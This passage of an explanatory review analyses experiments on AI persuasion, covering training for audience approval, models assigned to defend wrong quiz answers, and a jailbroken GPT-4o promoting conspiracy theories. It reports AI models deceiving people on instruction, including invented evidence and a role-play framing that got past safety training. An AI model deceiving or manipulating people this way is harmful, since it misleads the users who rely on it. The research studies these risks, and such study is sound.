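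Fine-tuning alone doesn't show that a model can become more persuasive and more accurate at once, because the gain in persuasion wasn't significant. The results come closer when the two methods are combined, with the reward model choosing among replies from a fine-tuned Llama. The smaller model's persuasive effect was 9.1 pp with both methods and 5.9 pp with neither, and the larger model's was 9.9 and 7.6 pp. If the two effects on accuracy add up, the combination was also about 2.7 points more accurate (4.89 − 2.22), although the missing strategy prompts affect this comparison too.

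In the third experiment, the researchers applied the reward model to GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, with 20 candidate replies per turn. Persuasion rose by 0.80 pp, while accuracy fell by 0.30 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. The gain in persuasion was smaller than with the Llama models, perhaps because these commercial models' replies vary less and give the reward model less to choose from.

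Persuasiveness and accuracy can rise together, as they do most clearly when models get larger. Hackenburg and colleagues gave a set of open models the same conversational training, so the models differed mainly in how much computation their original training used. With ten times as much computation, a model was on average 1.83 percentage points more persuasive and about 5 points more accurate, presumably because larger models have learned more facts and also argue better.

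The pattern did not hold for the commercial models, whose developers each use their own undisclosed training methods. The best example is the two versions of GPT-4o, which are thought to be the same size but differ in the further training OpenAI gave them. Across all conditions of the third experiment, the March 2025 version was 3.50 pp more persuasive than the August 2024 version. Without selection by the reward model, the gap was 3.15 pp and the newer version's accuracy was 12.53 points lower. An update to a general-purpose chatbot thus changed both persuasion and accuracy more than the researchers' reward model did for the Llama models.

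Newer models are sometimes less accurate than older ones. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5 was 13 points less accurate than GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released more than two years earlier. The most advanced models in these experiments date from early 2025. Because two versions of one model released less than a year apart can differ by 12 points, these percentages are a poor guide to the accuracy of models from late 2026.

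### Training on what an audience prefers

The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o can't show which part of OpenAI's training lowered accuracy. One possible explanation is that rewarding a model for pleasing its audience also rewards it for false claims that the audience likes. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

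GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who each read two competing messages, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate its own messages that a majority had preferred. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience members' written thoughts. The researchers then had the trained and untrained models compete on new material and used GPT-4o to check every message against its source for false or unsupported content.

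These are the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean that the audience liked the trained and untrained versions equally.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Messages with false content, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
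| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False content became more common in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. Training raised win rates with simulated readers, and people who compared Llama's sales pitches from before and after training also preferred the later version, in 520 of 925 cases (56%).

El and Zou describe the increases in relative terms, which makes them sound larger. The 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. For sales and elections, their abstract pairs a gain in win rate from one training run with an increase in false content from another. The table above takes both columns from the same run.

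Some of the increases are small enough to be chance. The researchers tested each model on 1,024 new items per task. If each model wrote one message per item, Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to 13. GPT-4o checked the messages three times, which reduces checking errors but doesn't make the sample larger. Only the two social media changes are clearly larger than this kind of noise. Qwen's false posts rose from about 17 to 49, while Llama's fell from about 80 to 57 even as its posts became more popular.

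El and Zou therefore provide evidence that training for approval can make a model less truthful, but not that it must. Their study also suggests why fine-tuning on persuasive dialogues didn't make the Llama models in the political experiments less truthful. Qwen was trained on its own winning messages, so it learned to imitate any false details that had helped it win. Those Llama models learned mostly from a more accurate model's conversations.

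### Possible explanations

The simplest explanation for the fall under the information prompt is that models run out of well-known facts. Any good model will remember perhaps five solid statistics about 20 mph limits. If it has to produce 25 claims, it will use these up early and go on to things it remembers less well. Consistent with this, across the four models in the third experiment, the more claims a model made under the information prompt, the more accuracy it lost.

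But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because models that made similar numbers of claims differed in accuracy. With the information prompt, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o made 10.9 claims per conversation and was 84% accurate. Without the prompt, the March 2025 version made 9.4 claims and was 78% accurate. Grok-3 without the prompt was about as accurate as GPT-4.5 with it (73% and 72%), although Grok-3 made 13.0 claims and GPT-4.5 made 22.3. Grok-3 might have fewer facts to draw on and run out sooner, but that explanation is less plausible for the two versions of GPT-4o, which are thought to be the same size.

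The information prompt may also lead to more specific claims, which are easier to get wrong. It tells the model to "cite specific studies and expert opinions" and to concentrate on "NEW information that they are unlikely to be aware of". Facts that few people know also tend to appear less often in training text. Each added detail is another chance for error. "Lower speeds reduce injuries" can be wrong in only one way, while "A 2021 study of 14,000 drivers found 17% fewer injuries" can have the wrong year, sample or result. If each of these three details has an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole claim is right only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73% of the time.

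An example in El and Zou fits this explanation. A news article reported that a bombing had killed at least 78 people. The untrained model's post didn't give a death toll, so it couldn't get it wrong. The posts from both trained versions were more specific. After the simpler training, the post correctly said at least 78, but after text feedback it wrongly said 80.

Selection could also favour false claims directly. Suppose a model drafts twelve replies about Ashcombe, where the speed limit cut injuries by 14%. Eleven drafts give the correct figure and one wrongly gives 40%. Picking a draft at random would show the error to about one participant in twelve. But a reward model that has learned that big numbers persuade would pick the wrong draft every time, even though the model that wrote it didn't intend to deceive anybody.

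This might be part of what happened to the Llama models. The reward model lowered their accuracy by 2.22 points while adding 1.15 claims, or about 1.9 points per additional claim. Under the information prompt, the commercial models lost between 0.6 and 1.3 points per additional claim. Selection therefore seems to have lowered accuracy by more than the extra claims would explain. The evidence is weak because it compares different models, and because the confidence interval for the 2.22 points (1.3 to 3.1) includes losses that the extra claims could explain.

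Accuracy fell under the information prompt even in experiments where many conversations didn't use a reward model, so selection by a reward model can't explain the fall. Reward models could still have played a part earlier, when the chatbots were trained. Developers often train chatbots on ratings of their answers, and raters who can't check every detail may prefer a confident, detailed answer to a correct but vague one. Differences in this training might explain why the two versions of GPT-4o, or GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, respond so differently to the same prompt. Outsiders can see that the training made a difference, but they can't tell which part of it was responsible while developers keep their methods private.

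Random assignment shows that the prompt lowers accuracy, and comparing the two versions of GPT-4o shows that training affects accuracy independently of model size. The existing data can't show whether the prompt lowers accuracy by increasing the number of claims or by making them more specific, because the prompt does both at once.

A further experiment could vary the number of claims and their specificity separately, by asking models for either five or twenty-five claims, and for either well-known facts or new and specific ones. If models mainly run out of facts, accuracy should fall as the number of claims rises, even when models may use familiar material. If specificity is the problem, five obscure claims should already be less accurate than five familiar ones. Researchers could also check whether accuracy declines during a conversation, as it should if the best-known facts come first.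 Hackenburg and colleagues have the conversations needed for this test, but haven't made the raw logs public because of participants' privacy.

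## Experiments in which the model argues for a wrong answer

Policy questions work well for testing whether made-up evidence makes a model more persuasive, and in the political experiments it had no measurable effect. They work less well for measuring harm, because they usually have no correct answer for the model to talk people out of. Several research teams have therefore told a model to defend the wrong answer to a factual quiz question. The model's goal is then deceptive whatever it writes, and researchers can measure its success directly by how many people answer correctly.

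### Paid persuaders against Claude

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 Americans for such an experiment in February 2025. They assigned 888 participants to take a quiz and 354 to act as persuaders. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each of the quiz's ten two-option questions, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer, so almost every quiz taker with a persuader saw arguments for both right and wrong answers.

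Participants received a £5 fee, and the researchers paid £10 bonuses to the 50 most persuasive humans, the 50 most accurate quiz takers with a partner and the 25 most accurate who worked alone. Earlier comparisons often used human persuaders who had little reason to try hard, which makes the model look more persuasive by comparison. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that the partner's input "may or may not be helpful". The researchers banned web searches, so people had only their own knowledge and what they could learn from their partner in up to three minutes per question.

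Some questions were ordinary trivia, such as whether Darwin sailed on the Beagle. Others paired the right answer with an invented one, such as whether Edvard Munch is famous for *The Scream* or *The Ballet of the Swan*, which doesn't exist. A third set asked about events two weeks ahead, such as whether the Tesla share price would rise. Persuaders saw the correct answers to the first two kinds and the recent trend for the third. Claude's instructions described the task as a role-play that its partner had agreed to, and allowed it to lie no matter which answer it was defending.

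| Condition | Followed the persuader | Answered correctly | Difference from working alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | n/a | 70.2% | n/a |
| Claude, for the right answer | 88.6% | 82.4% | +12.2 |
| Human, for the right answer | 85.1% | 78.0% | +7.8 |
| Claude, for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 55.1% | −15.1 |
| Human, for the wrong answer | 35.4% | 62.4% | −7.8 |

Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans whether it argued for right or wrong answers, and when it argued for wrong ones, it reduced people's accuracy about twice as much as the humans did. Its safety training evidently didn't stop it from misleading people once the instructions presented the deception as a game.

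The first two columns don't match exactly because of the forecasting questions. On those questions, following a "truthful" persuader meant betting that the recent trend would continue, which was correct for 14 of the 18. Without the forecasting questions, Claude raised accuracy by about 14 points and lowered it by about 19.

### Comparing the two directions

People followed Claude 89% of the time when it was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. Most of this gap reflects what people already knew. Quiz takers who worked alone chose the right answer 70% of the time, so without hearing any argument they would have agreed with Claude 70% of the time when it was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong.

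Measured against people working alone, Claude had a slightly larger effect when it argued for the wrong answer (15.1 points against 12.2). But it also had more room to do harm than good, since it could only correct the 29.8% of answers that would have been wrong and could spoil the 70.2% that would have been right. As a share of the available room, the net effects were

right answers: 12.2 / 29.8 ≈ 41%

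wrong answers: 15.1 / 70.2 ≈ 22%

By this measure, Claude was nearly twice as effective when it argued for the truth. When Liu and colleagues excluded the 12 questions that more than 90% of people got right on their own, Claude's gain from truthful persuasion rose to 15.3 points and its damage from deceptive persuasion fell to 10.9, so the gain, previously the smaller effect, became the larger. The experiment shows that a model can persuade people of both true and false answers, but which is easier depends on the questions and on how one measures persuasion.

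In a follow-up with 559 people, the researchers used DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. People working alone got 75.3% right. With DeepSeek arguing for the right answer they got 83.6%, and with DeepSeek arguing for the wrong one they got 57.8%, which is 17.5 points lower than working alone. The follow-up had no human persuaders, so the researchers compared DeepSeek with the humans from the first study on the question types that both studies used. DeepSeek persuaded people more often than the humans did only when arguing for wrong answers, which people accepted 34.7% of the time from DeepSeek and 28.2% of the time from humans. This comparison is weaker than the one for Claude because the researchers didn't assign people at random between the two studies.

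### Why Claude had the advantage

Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while the human persuaders wrote 14. Claude also used longer sentences and harder vocabulary, hedged less, and more often used maximizers such as "absolutely", "completely" and "totally".

Liu and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much each difference between Claude and the human persuaders contributed to Claude's lead in compliance, the share of questions on which people followed the persuader. The method multiplies how much more of a feature Claude used by how much more often people followed a persuader who used more of it. Claude used about 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words than humans did, and compliance was about 10 percentage points higher for each additional maximizer per 100 words. The product is about 1.5 points, or a fifth of Claude's overall lead of 7.6 points.

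When the researchers analyzed all five features together, only maximizers had a statistically significant effect. The researchers conclude that Claude's confident style may explain part of its advantage. The evidence for this is thin, because they did not randomize the persuaders' wording, and DeepSeek used maximizers even more often than Claude but was less persuasive.

Message length may matter more than maximizers. Its estimated contribution in the same analysis was 4.8 points, over three times theirs, but the uncertainty range (−1.4 to 10.9) includes zero. Longer messages usually have room for more claims, and in the political experiments conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive. The quiz analysis measured length and vocabulary but didn't count factual claims, so it can't establish whether information density also predicted persuasion here.

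Claude's advantage over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It began at about 13 points and fell by about one point per question. The decline came from the questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer, where compliance fell by 1.6 points per question. Compliance did not decline significantly when Claude argued for the right answer.

One reason may be that people caught Claude lying. The researchers compared compliance before and after cases in which Claude argued for a wrong answer and the quiz taker remained at least 80% confident in the right one. Compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Among people with human partners, it hardly changed (60.0% before and 59.1% after), so the drop is probably not just because people who catch a lie know more and are harder to persuade in general, which should apply equally to both groups. Recognising a lie therefore seems to have reduced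 Claude's influence on later questions, including those where it was right.

### Advisers with a record

Jones and colleagues studied this loss of trust directly by giving people an adviser that had been right every time, half of the time or never. Participants first answered 30 hard questions and stated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with the adviser for up to five minutes each. The first four conversations established the adviser's record. In the fifth, the adviser always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers measured how many people switched answers.

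Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation ("feedback" in the table), and others didn't. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth. The researchers explicitly allowed the models to produce false information. Nobody earned extra money for correct answers. The first two experiments had 123 and 128 students, the third had 420, and the fourth had 386 adults recruited online, some of whom served as advisers.

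| Experiment | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third, with feedback | 67% | n/a | 21% |
| Third, no feedback | 38% | n/a | 48% |
| Fourth, GPT-5, with feedback | 90% | 55% | n/a |
| Fourth, human adviser, with feedback | 51% | 45% | n/a |

The figures are the shares of people who ended up with the adviser's answer on the fifth question. They are best compared within a row, because the type of question used differed between experiments. In the first two, the participant had felt very unsure about the fifth question, with an average confidence of just over 20%. In the third, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser had to talk them out of the correct answer.

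People who are unsure may change their answer even without good reason. Jones and colleagues assumed that someone with confidence *c* in their first answer would switch by chance with probability

(1 − *c*) / 2

At a confidence of 21%, this is about 40%. In the first experiment, an adviser still persuaded 61% of participants after it had been wrong four times in a row and they had been told so each time. By the same formula, only about 3% of people in the third experiment would have switched by chance.

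With feedback, people trusted reliable models much more than unreliable ones. Without it, a model's record made no detectable difference, and a model that had always been wrong did as well as one that had always been right. This seems to conflict with the quiz experiment, where people became more sceptical of Claude even though they didn't learn the correct answers until the end. The questions may explain the difference, because many in the quiz were easy enough for people to be sure that Claude was wrong, such as the surname of the author of *1984*. In the 30-question survey, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were incorrect, so disagreeing with the adviser was much weaker evidence that it was wrong.

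A reliable record can also make a later falsehood more effective. In the third experiment, people received feedback confirming that the model was right four times. It then argued against a correct answer that they were 95% sure of, and two-thirds of them gave that answer up. The figure was 38% when the model had been equally reliable but people had received no feedback.

Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in these models and lose it when they learn of errors. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation. After four correct answers it persuaded 90%, which wasn't a significant increase. A comparison that better balances true and false answers does show a rise, from 74% to 90%, but the researchers only made it after seeing the data.

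Even participants who noticed the errors couldn't tell why the adviser made them. They rated honest mistakes and instructions to mislead as about equally likely explanations. In the first experiment, the average ratings for the adviser that was always wrong were 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale.

### The advantage of being right

The fourth experiment also gave the clearest test of whether true answers are easier to defend. On the fifth question, human advisers persuaded 65% of people when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood. For GPT-5, the figures were 78% and 63%. The advantage of arguing for the truth was statistically significant for humans but only marginally significant for GPT-5 (*p* = 0.06, meaning a gap at least this large would occur about 6% of the time if truth made no difference).

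Jones and colleagues suggest that a skilled persuader can make almost any case sound good, while a weaker one depends more on the case being true. Humans may also find it hard to lie. When human advisers had to argue against the answer they had given themselves, they persuaded 74% of people when arguing for a true answer but only 26% when arguing for a false one. When they argued for their own answer, the gap was much smaller (56% and 43%).

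The difference these explanations address may not exist. The gap was 32 points for humans and 15 for GPT-5, but the experiment was too small to show that the two differ (*p* = 0.27). The researchers did find a significant advantage for models when they combined the first and last conversations from all four experiments, leaving out those where the adviser's record could have affected the result. The models persuaded 81% of people when arguing for true answers and 71% when arguing for false ones.

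In the combined data, the advantage of true answers over false ones was about 1 point among people who were 50% sure of their first answer and 17 points among those who were 90% sure. Nearly all of this difference came from people whose first answer was right, who were harder to persuade the more confident they were. The advantage appeared only in conversation, and there was none when participants received just a one-line message naming an answer.

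This protection covers a limited set of cases. People were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and they are more likely to consult a chatbot about things they are unsure of.

Part of the advantage of true answers also came from models conceding. They conceded on 8% of the false answers they had to defend, but on only one of 1,467 true ones. Nearly half of these concessions involved a question about when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, and reaches full size on day 10, was half that size. The answer is day 9, and models told to argue for day 5 conceded 54% of the time. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, although the researchers had dropped the sourdough question by then. Without the concessions, the overall advantage in the combined data fell just short of statistical significance, but the effect of confidence remained. A model that follows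 its instructions more reliably would therefore be at less of a disadvantage when arguing for a false answer.

Finally, the true answer is usually the one the model would give if asked directly, so the experiments can't separate an advantage for truth from an advantage for whatever answer the model's training favours. A developer might remove the advantage by training a model to favour a false answer, but only if the advantage comes from training rather than from truth.

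### Explanations and written arguments

Earlier experiments used written text instead of conversations, in which a persuader can respond to doubts. Text makes it easier to control what people read. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), researchers asked 1,192 people how much they believed true and false news headlines, before and after an AI system gave its verdict. GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, wrote explanations for the verdicts by completing the phrase "This is true because..." or "This is false because...". For deceptive explanations, the researchers gave it the wrong phrase for the headline.

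One group saw only the wrong verdict, and another saw the wrong verdict with GPT-3's explanation. Comparing the two groups separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of being told that a headline is true. Deceptive systems that gave explanations were more convincing than honest ones and could increase belief in misinformation.

Comparing deceptive systems with honest ones requires care because they push people in opposite directions. Suppose readers already give a false headline a rating of 20 out of 100. An honest explanation can lower the rating by at most 20 points, while a deceptive one can raise it by up to 80. If the deceptive explanation moves the rating more, the reason could be the starting point rather than the explanation's persuasive power.

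The experiment also examined the role of logical validity, meaning whether the conclusion would follow if the stated reasons were true. Suppose an explanation reads, "The story about a plane landing at Ashcombe airport is false because Ashcombe is a small town." Even readers who know nothing about Ashcombe can notice that small towns may have airports. If the reason given is instead "because Ashcombe has no airport", the reasoning is valid, and readers have to know or look up whether the premise is true. Checking the logic can therefore expose invalid reasoning, but it can't expose a false premise. Models similarly had trouble defending a wrong answer to the sourdough question because anyone could work out the right answer by halving once.

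In April 2024, Anthropic published an early test of written arguments in which one of the prompts allowed the model to make things up. It compared three generations of its Claude models and found each more persuasive than the one before. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then its most capable model, did not differ statistically in persuasiveness from arguments written by humans. Axios reported this under the headline *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans* (2024), which is a stronger claim, because finding no significant difference doesn't prove that two groups are equal. Both findings compare models with each other or with people, so they don't show whether making things up made the arguments more persuasive.

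In later work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than paid humans, although the task was different and involved live conversations about facts. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), telling a model to emphasise facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction to persuade, while tailoring the message to the individual added less than one percentage point, and neither gain required permission to make things up.

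### Honest and dishonest arguments for the same answer

The designs differ in what was false and in what the researchers compared it with:

| Study | What was false | Who chose it | What readers could check | What deception was compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | The answer, and often the claims for it | Researchers chose the answer, persuaders the claims | Own knowledge and replies to questions | Arguing for the right answer; no persuader |
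| Jones and colleagues | The answer, and usually the claims for it | Researchers chose the answer, advisers the claims | The same, plus correct answers after each chat for some | Arguing for the right answer; a bare hint |
| *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* | The verdict and the explanation | Researchers chose the verdict, GPT-3 the explanation | Own knowledge and the logic of the explanation | An honest explanation; a wrong verdict alone |
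| Anthropic | Possibly the evidence, under one prompt | The model | The written argument | Other prompts; human writers |

In the first three studies, the comparison with honest persuasion changes the answer as well as the honesty of the argument. The effect of lying itself is the difference between two ways of defending the same wrong answer:

effect of lying = effect of (wrong answer, lies allowed) − effect of (wrong answer, true statements only)

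The quiz experiment measured only the first of these two effects. About 30% of answers were wrong when people worked alone, and 45% when Claude argued for the wrong answer. The published figures are compatible with lying having caused a little of this increase or most of it. Suppose another group had talked to Claude under instructions to defend the same wrong answers using only true statements. Lying would have added 2 percentage points if 43% of that group's answers had been wrong, and 14 points if 31% had been wrong.

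In one chat, DeepSeek came close to defending a wrong answer honestly. The question was whether "Luther" was the *first* name of the man who began the Reformation in Germany. DeepSeek argued that it was, relying on the familiar story of Luther posting his theses in Wittenberg and never mentioning first names. Its account was broadly accurate but drew attention away from the word "first". Claude, defending the same answer in another chat, invented monastery records that listed him as "Brother Luther".

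The hints in the third adviser experiment come closer to isolating the effect of argument. Without feedback, a one-line message naming the wrong answer persuaded 16% to 19% of people, and a conversation persuaded 38% to 48%. Conversation is clearly more persuasive than a bare assertion, but the difference could come from false evidence, misleading truths, flattery or just the attention.

Jones and colleagues also used a language model to label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations. After controlling for whether the adviser's answer was true, they found that misleading statements were associated with about 50% higher odds of persuading someone. Flattery had a similar association, but false statements were not associated with success. These are only correlations, and the labels for misleading statements were the least reliable. The use of false statements also varied little, since models made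 them in 94% of the conversations in which they defended a false answer. Only 51 conversations overall contained misleading statements without any false ones.

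## Arguing for conspiracy theories, with and without a rule to be accurate

Costello and colleagues came close to making the missing comparison between honest and dishonest arguments for the same false conclusion. They released three experiments in January 2026 as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, and the July version of the paper has four. When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, it raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it lowered it. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, it lowered belief as effectively as before but raised it much less. Some of that reduction came from the model not arguing for the theory at all, so the absence of lies doesn't explain all of it.

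### The four experiments

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave reasons for both their belief and their doubt. Common choices included the Kennedy assassination, 9/11, COVID-19 and election fraud. A language model checked that the answer expressed real uncertainty. Participants then rated the theory from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned half of them to a model that promoted the theory and half to one that debunked it. After up to ten messages, participants rated the theory again.

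Starting near the middle makes the two directions easier to compare than in the quiz experiments. But the results only cover people who already thought the theory might be true, and a model may do much worse with people who find it absurd.

The first experiment used a "jailbroken" GPT-4o, which the AI safety organisation FAR.AI had fine-tuned to rarely refuse requests. Its instructions described the conversation as research on persuasion, told it to be as persuasive as possible and explicitly allowed it to lie and invent evidence, whether it was arguing for a conspiracy theory or debunking one. The second experiment gave the same instructions to the standard GPT-4o, and the third added the truth constraint.

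| Experiment | Rule on honesty | Belief after promotion (points) | Belief after debunking (points) | Mean rating of claims, promoting / debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: jailbroken GPT-4o | May lie | about +14 | similar to the third | 70 / 79 |
| Second: standard GPT-4o | May lie | about +12 | similar to the third | 77 / 89 |
| Third: standard GPT-4o | Accurate arguments only | +4.8 (2.8 to 6.9) | −11.2 (−13.5 to −9.0) | 90 / 91 |

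The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The two approximate figures are estimates from the third experiment's results, and the next part of this section shows the arithmetic.

The researchers used GPT-4 to list the claims in each conversation and Sonar Pro, a Perplexity model that searches the web, to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Sonar Pro rated 95,705 claims across the three experiments, about 40 per conversation. The table shows mean ratings, not the share of claims rated above 50.

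Even when allowed to lie, the models mostly made claims that the scorer rated as accurate. In the first experiment, 19.7% of the claims that promoted a conspiracy theory scored below 40 for accuracy, compared with 10.0% of the claims that debunked one. The standard GPT-4o's claims were more accurate than the jailbroken version's under the same instructions. But the standard model's safety training did not stop it from promoting conspiracy theories, and it was about as good at promoting them as debunking them.

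The later version of the paper extends the comparison to several frontier models that had their normal safety training and were allowed to lie. Costello and colleagues found no consistent advantage for the truth across these models, so the result isn't limited to GPT-4o. One of the models, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the conspiracy theories.

### The truth constraint

Under the accuracy constraint, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to use every persuasive tool it had "without lying or inventing evidence", and to optimise for both accuracy and persuasion. The rule applied even if the conspiracy "did not actually occur". They gave the same rule to the model that debunked conspiracies.

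The rule to be accurate is the reverse of Hackenburg and colleagues' deceptive-information prompt, and it seems to have changed the content much more. Their prompt raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The mean accuracy rating of claims promoting a conspiracy theory rose from 77 in the second experiment to 90 in the third, and the gap in accuracy between promotion and debunking almost disappeared.

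Costello and colleagues infer that the model's earlier falsehoods were at least partly "volitional", because it evidently knew which false claims to avoid once it had to be accurate. In Jones and Bergen's terms, the falsehoods look more like strategic deception than hallucination. That reading is reasonable, but the model could also have raised its score by making vaguer claims, without knowing which of its specific claims were false. Checking whether the claims became less specific would help separate these explanations.

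Under the constraint, promotion raised belief by only 4.8 points, less than half as much as debunking lowered it. But GPT-4o also tried to promote the theory in only 85.4% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In the rest, belief *fell* by an average of 14.4 points. If *x* is the average rise in the conversations where the model did try, then

0.854*x* − 0.146 × 14.4 = 4.8

which gives *x* ≈ 8.1 points. When GPT-4o tried to promote a conspiracy theory using only accurate arguments, it therefore still raised belief substantially.

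The paper reports a "67% relative efficacy reduction" in these conversations compared with the second experiment, and a 58% reduction compared with the first. These percentages don't fit its other results. If a 67% reduction had left an effect of 8.1 points, the standard GPT-4o would have raised belief by about 25 points in the second experiment, more than twice as much as debunking lowered it. But the researchers report that the two effects were similar. The figures make sense if 67% and 58% are the shares of the effect that *remained*. Promotion would then have raised belief by 8.1 / 0.67 ≈ 12 points in the second experiment and 8.1 / 0.58 ≈ 14 in the first.

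On that reading, the constraint lowered the effect of promotion from about 12 points to 4.8, a loss of roughly 60%. The loss has two parts:

weaker persuasion when the model tried: 12.1 − 8.1 ≈ 4.0 points

conversations where it didn't try: 0.146 × (8.1 + 14.4) ≈ 3.3 points

Nearly half of the loss therefore came from conversations in which the model didn't follow instructions. A campaign that could get a model to cooperate would lose about a third of its effect by sticking to accurate claims, not 60%.

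The theories that GPT-4o was willing to promote may also have been easier to promote. For the conversations in both groups, the researchers therefore generated the first reply that the model would have given under the opposite instruction. They then compared only the theories that it would have argued both for and against. Promotion still had a smaller effect than debunking, by 3.2 points, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 6.1. Because that interval nearly reaches zero, the evidence that truth had an advantage beyond the effect of the model's refusals is fairly weak.

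The comparison between the second and third experiments is also weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people between them. The later group could have been harder to win over to a conspiracy theory to begin with. Debunking worked about equally well in all three experiments, which makes a general difference in openness to persuasion less likely, but the groups could still have differed in how open they were to arguments for a conspiracy theory.

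### Refusal and weaker effort

The researchers used a tool from FAR.AI's Attempt to Persuade Eval to measure compliance. The eval tests whether models are willing to argue for harmful or disputed positions. One model tries to persuade another, which plays a sceptical user, and a third judges whether each message contains an attempt at persuasion (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025, *It's the Thought that Counts*). The eval doesn't measure whether these attempts succeed, because an argument that fails with one person might work on another.

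To check the judge, three researchers labelled a sample of messages. The judge agreed with their majority verdict 84% of the time. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.66, where 1 is perfect. By design, the sample included many hard cases and left out plain refusals, so agreement in ordinary use is probably higher. However, it didn't include the test's conspiracy theories, where the difference between explaining a theory and advocating it may be especially hard to judge.

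Costello and colleagues applied the judge only to the model's first reply. This works for outright refusals but can miss conversations in which the model starts by promoting the theory and then changes course. They read 60 conversations counted as failed attempts and found that GPT-4o often began by advocating the theory and ended by arguing against it as it brought in accurate facts. Some conversations counted as compliant may have shifted in the same way after a more persuasive first reply.

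Even a small share of these could change the result. Suppose that in 10% of the "compliant" conversations the model later turned against the theory and lowered belief by 14.4 points, as it did in the failed attempts. The average for the other 90% would then be (8.1 + 1.44) / 0.9 ≈ 10.6 points, close to the 12 points that GPT-4o achieved with permission to lie. Most of the apparent advantage of lying would then be due to the model no longer arguing for the theory in some of the constrained conversations. Some unconstrained conversations may have drifted as well, and excluding them would raise that average too. In longer tests, Kowal and colleagues found that attempts to persuade became less common as conversations went on, even without a truth constraint.

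Researchers could better estimate how much lies add to persuasion by giving the truth constraint to a model that rarely refuses, like the jailbroken GPT-4o. Kowal and colleagues tested such a model on extremely harmful topics, such as incitement to violence. It refused to argue for them at most 2% of the time, while the standard version refused 9% to 39% of the time, depending on the kind of topic. Judging whole conversations instead of first replies would improve the estimate further.

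### Models that refuse to promote conspiracy theories

GPT-5.2's near-total refusal shows that a developer can build a capable model that hardly ever promotes conspiracy theories on request. It doesn't show how well the model would have promoted them if it had agreed. Costello and colleagues separate these questions by writing the probability that an AI deceives someone as a product:

P(deceives) = P(acts deceptively) × P(persuades, if it acts deceptively)

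Refusal lowers the first factor, while a truth constraint can lower both.

Earlier models rarely refused to argue for conspiracy theories. In 2025, Kowal and colleagues tested ten models on 600 topics, and only Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused to argue for some conspiracy theories. Developers seemed to have trained their models more thoroughly to refuse direct help with harmful acts than to refuse to persuade others to commit them. On 100 extremely harmful topics, GPT-4o refused every request for direct help but tried to persuade someone on 59.

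The results for newer models are mixed. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 15% to 20% of the time when the topic was a conspiracy theory or weakening human control of AI, up from about zero earlier. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, including on extreme topics where its predecessor had complied 35% of the time.

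OpenAI's GPT-5.1 refused 15–20% of the time and GPT-5.2 nearly 100%, but the update may not explain the whole difference because the tests used different instructions. Costello and colleagues explicitly allowed the model to lie, which could itself make a cautious model refuse. Measuring the update's effect would require testing the same model with both sets of instructions.

The reasoning setting can also affect how often a model refuses. On extremely harmful topics, Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion about 90% of the time when it reasoned briefly before answering and about 25% when it reasoned at length. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted it with either setting. Kowal and colleagues also found large changes between successive releases of Gemini, so a low rate in one version doesn't guarantee a low rate in the next.

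### Promoting a false theory with true claims

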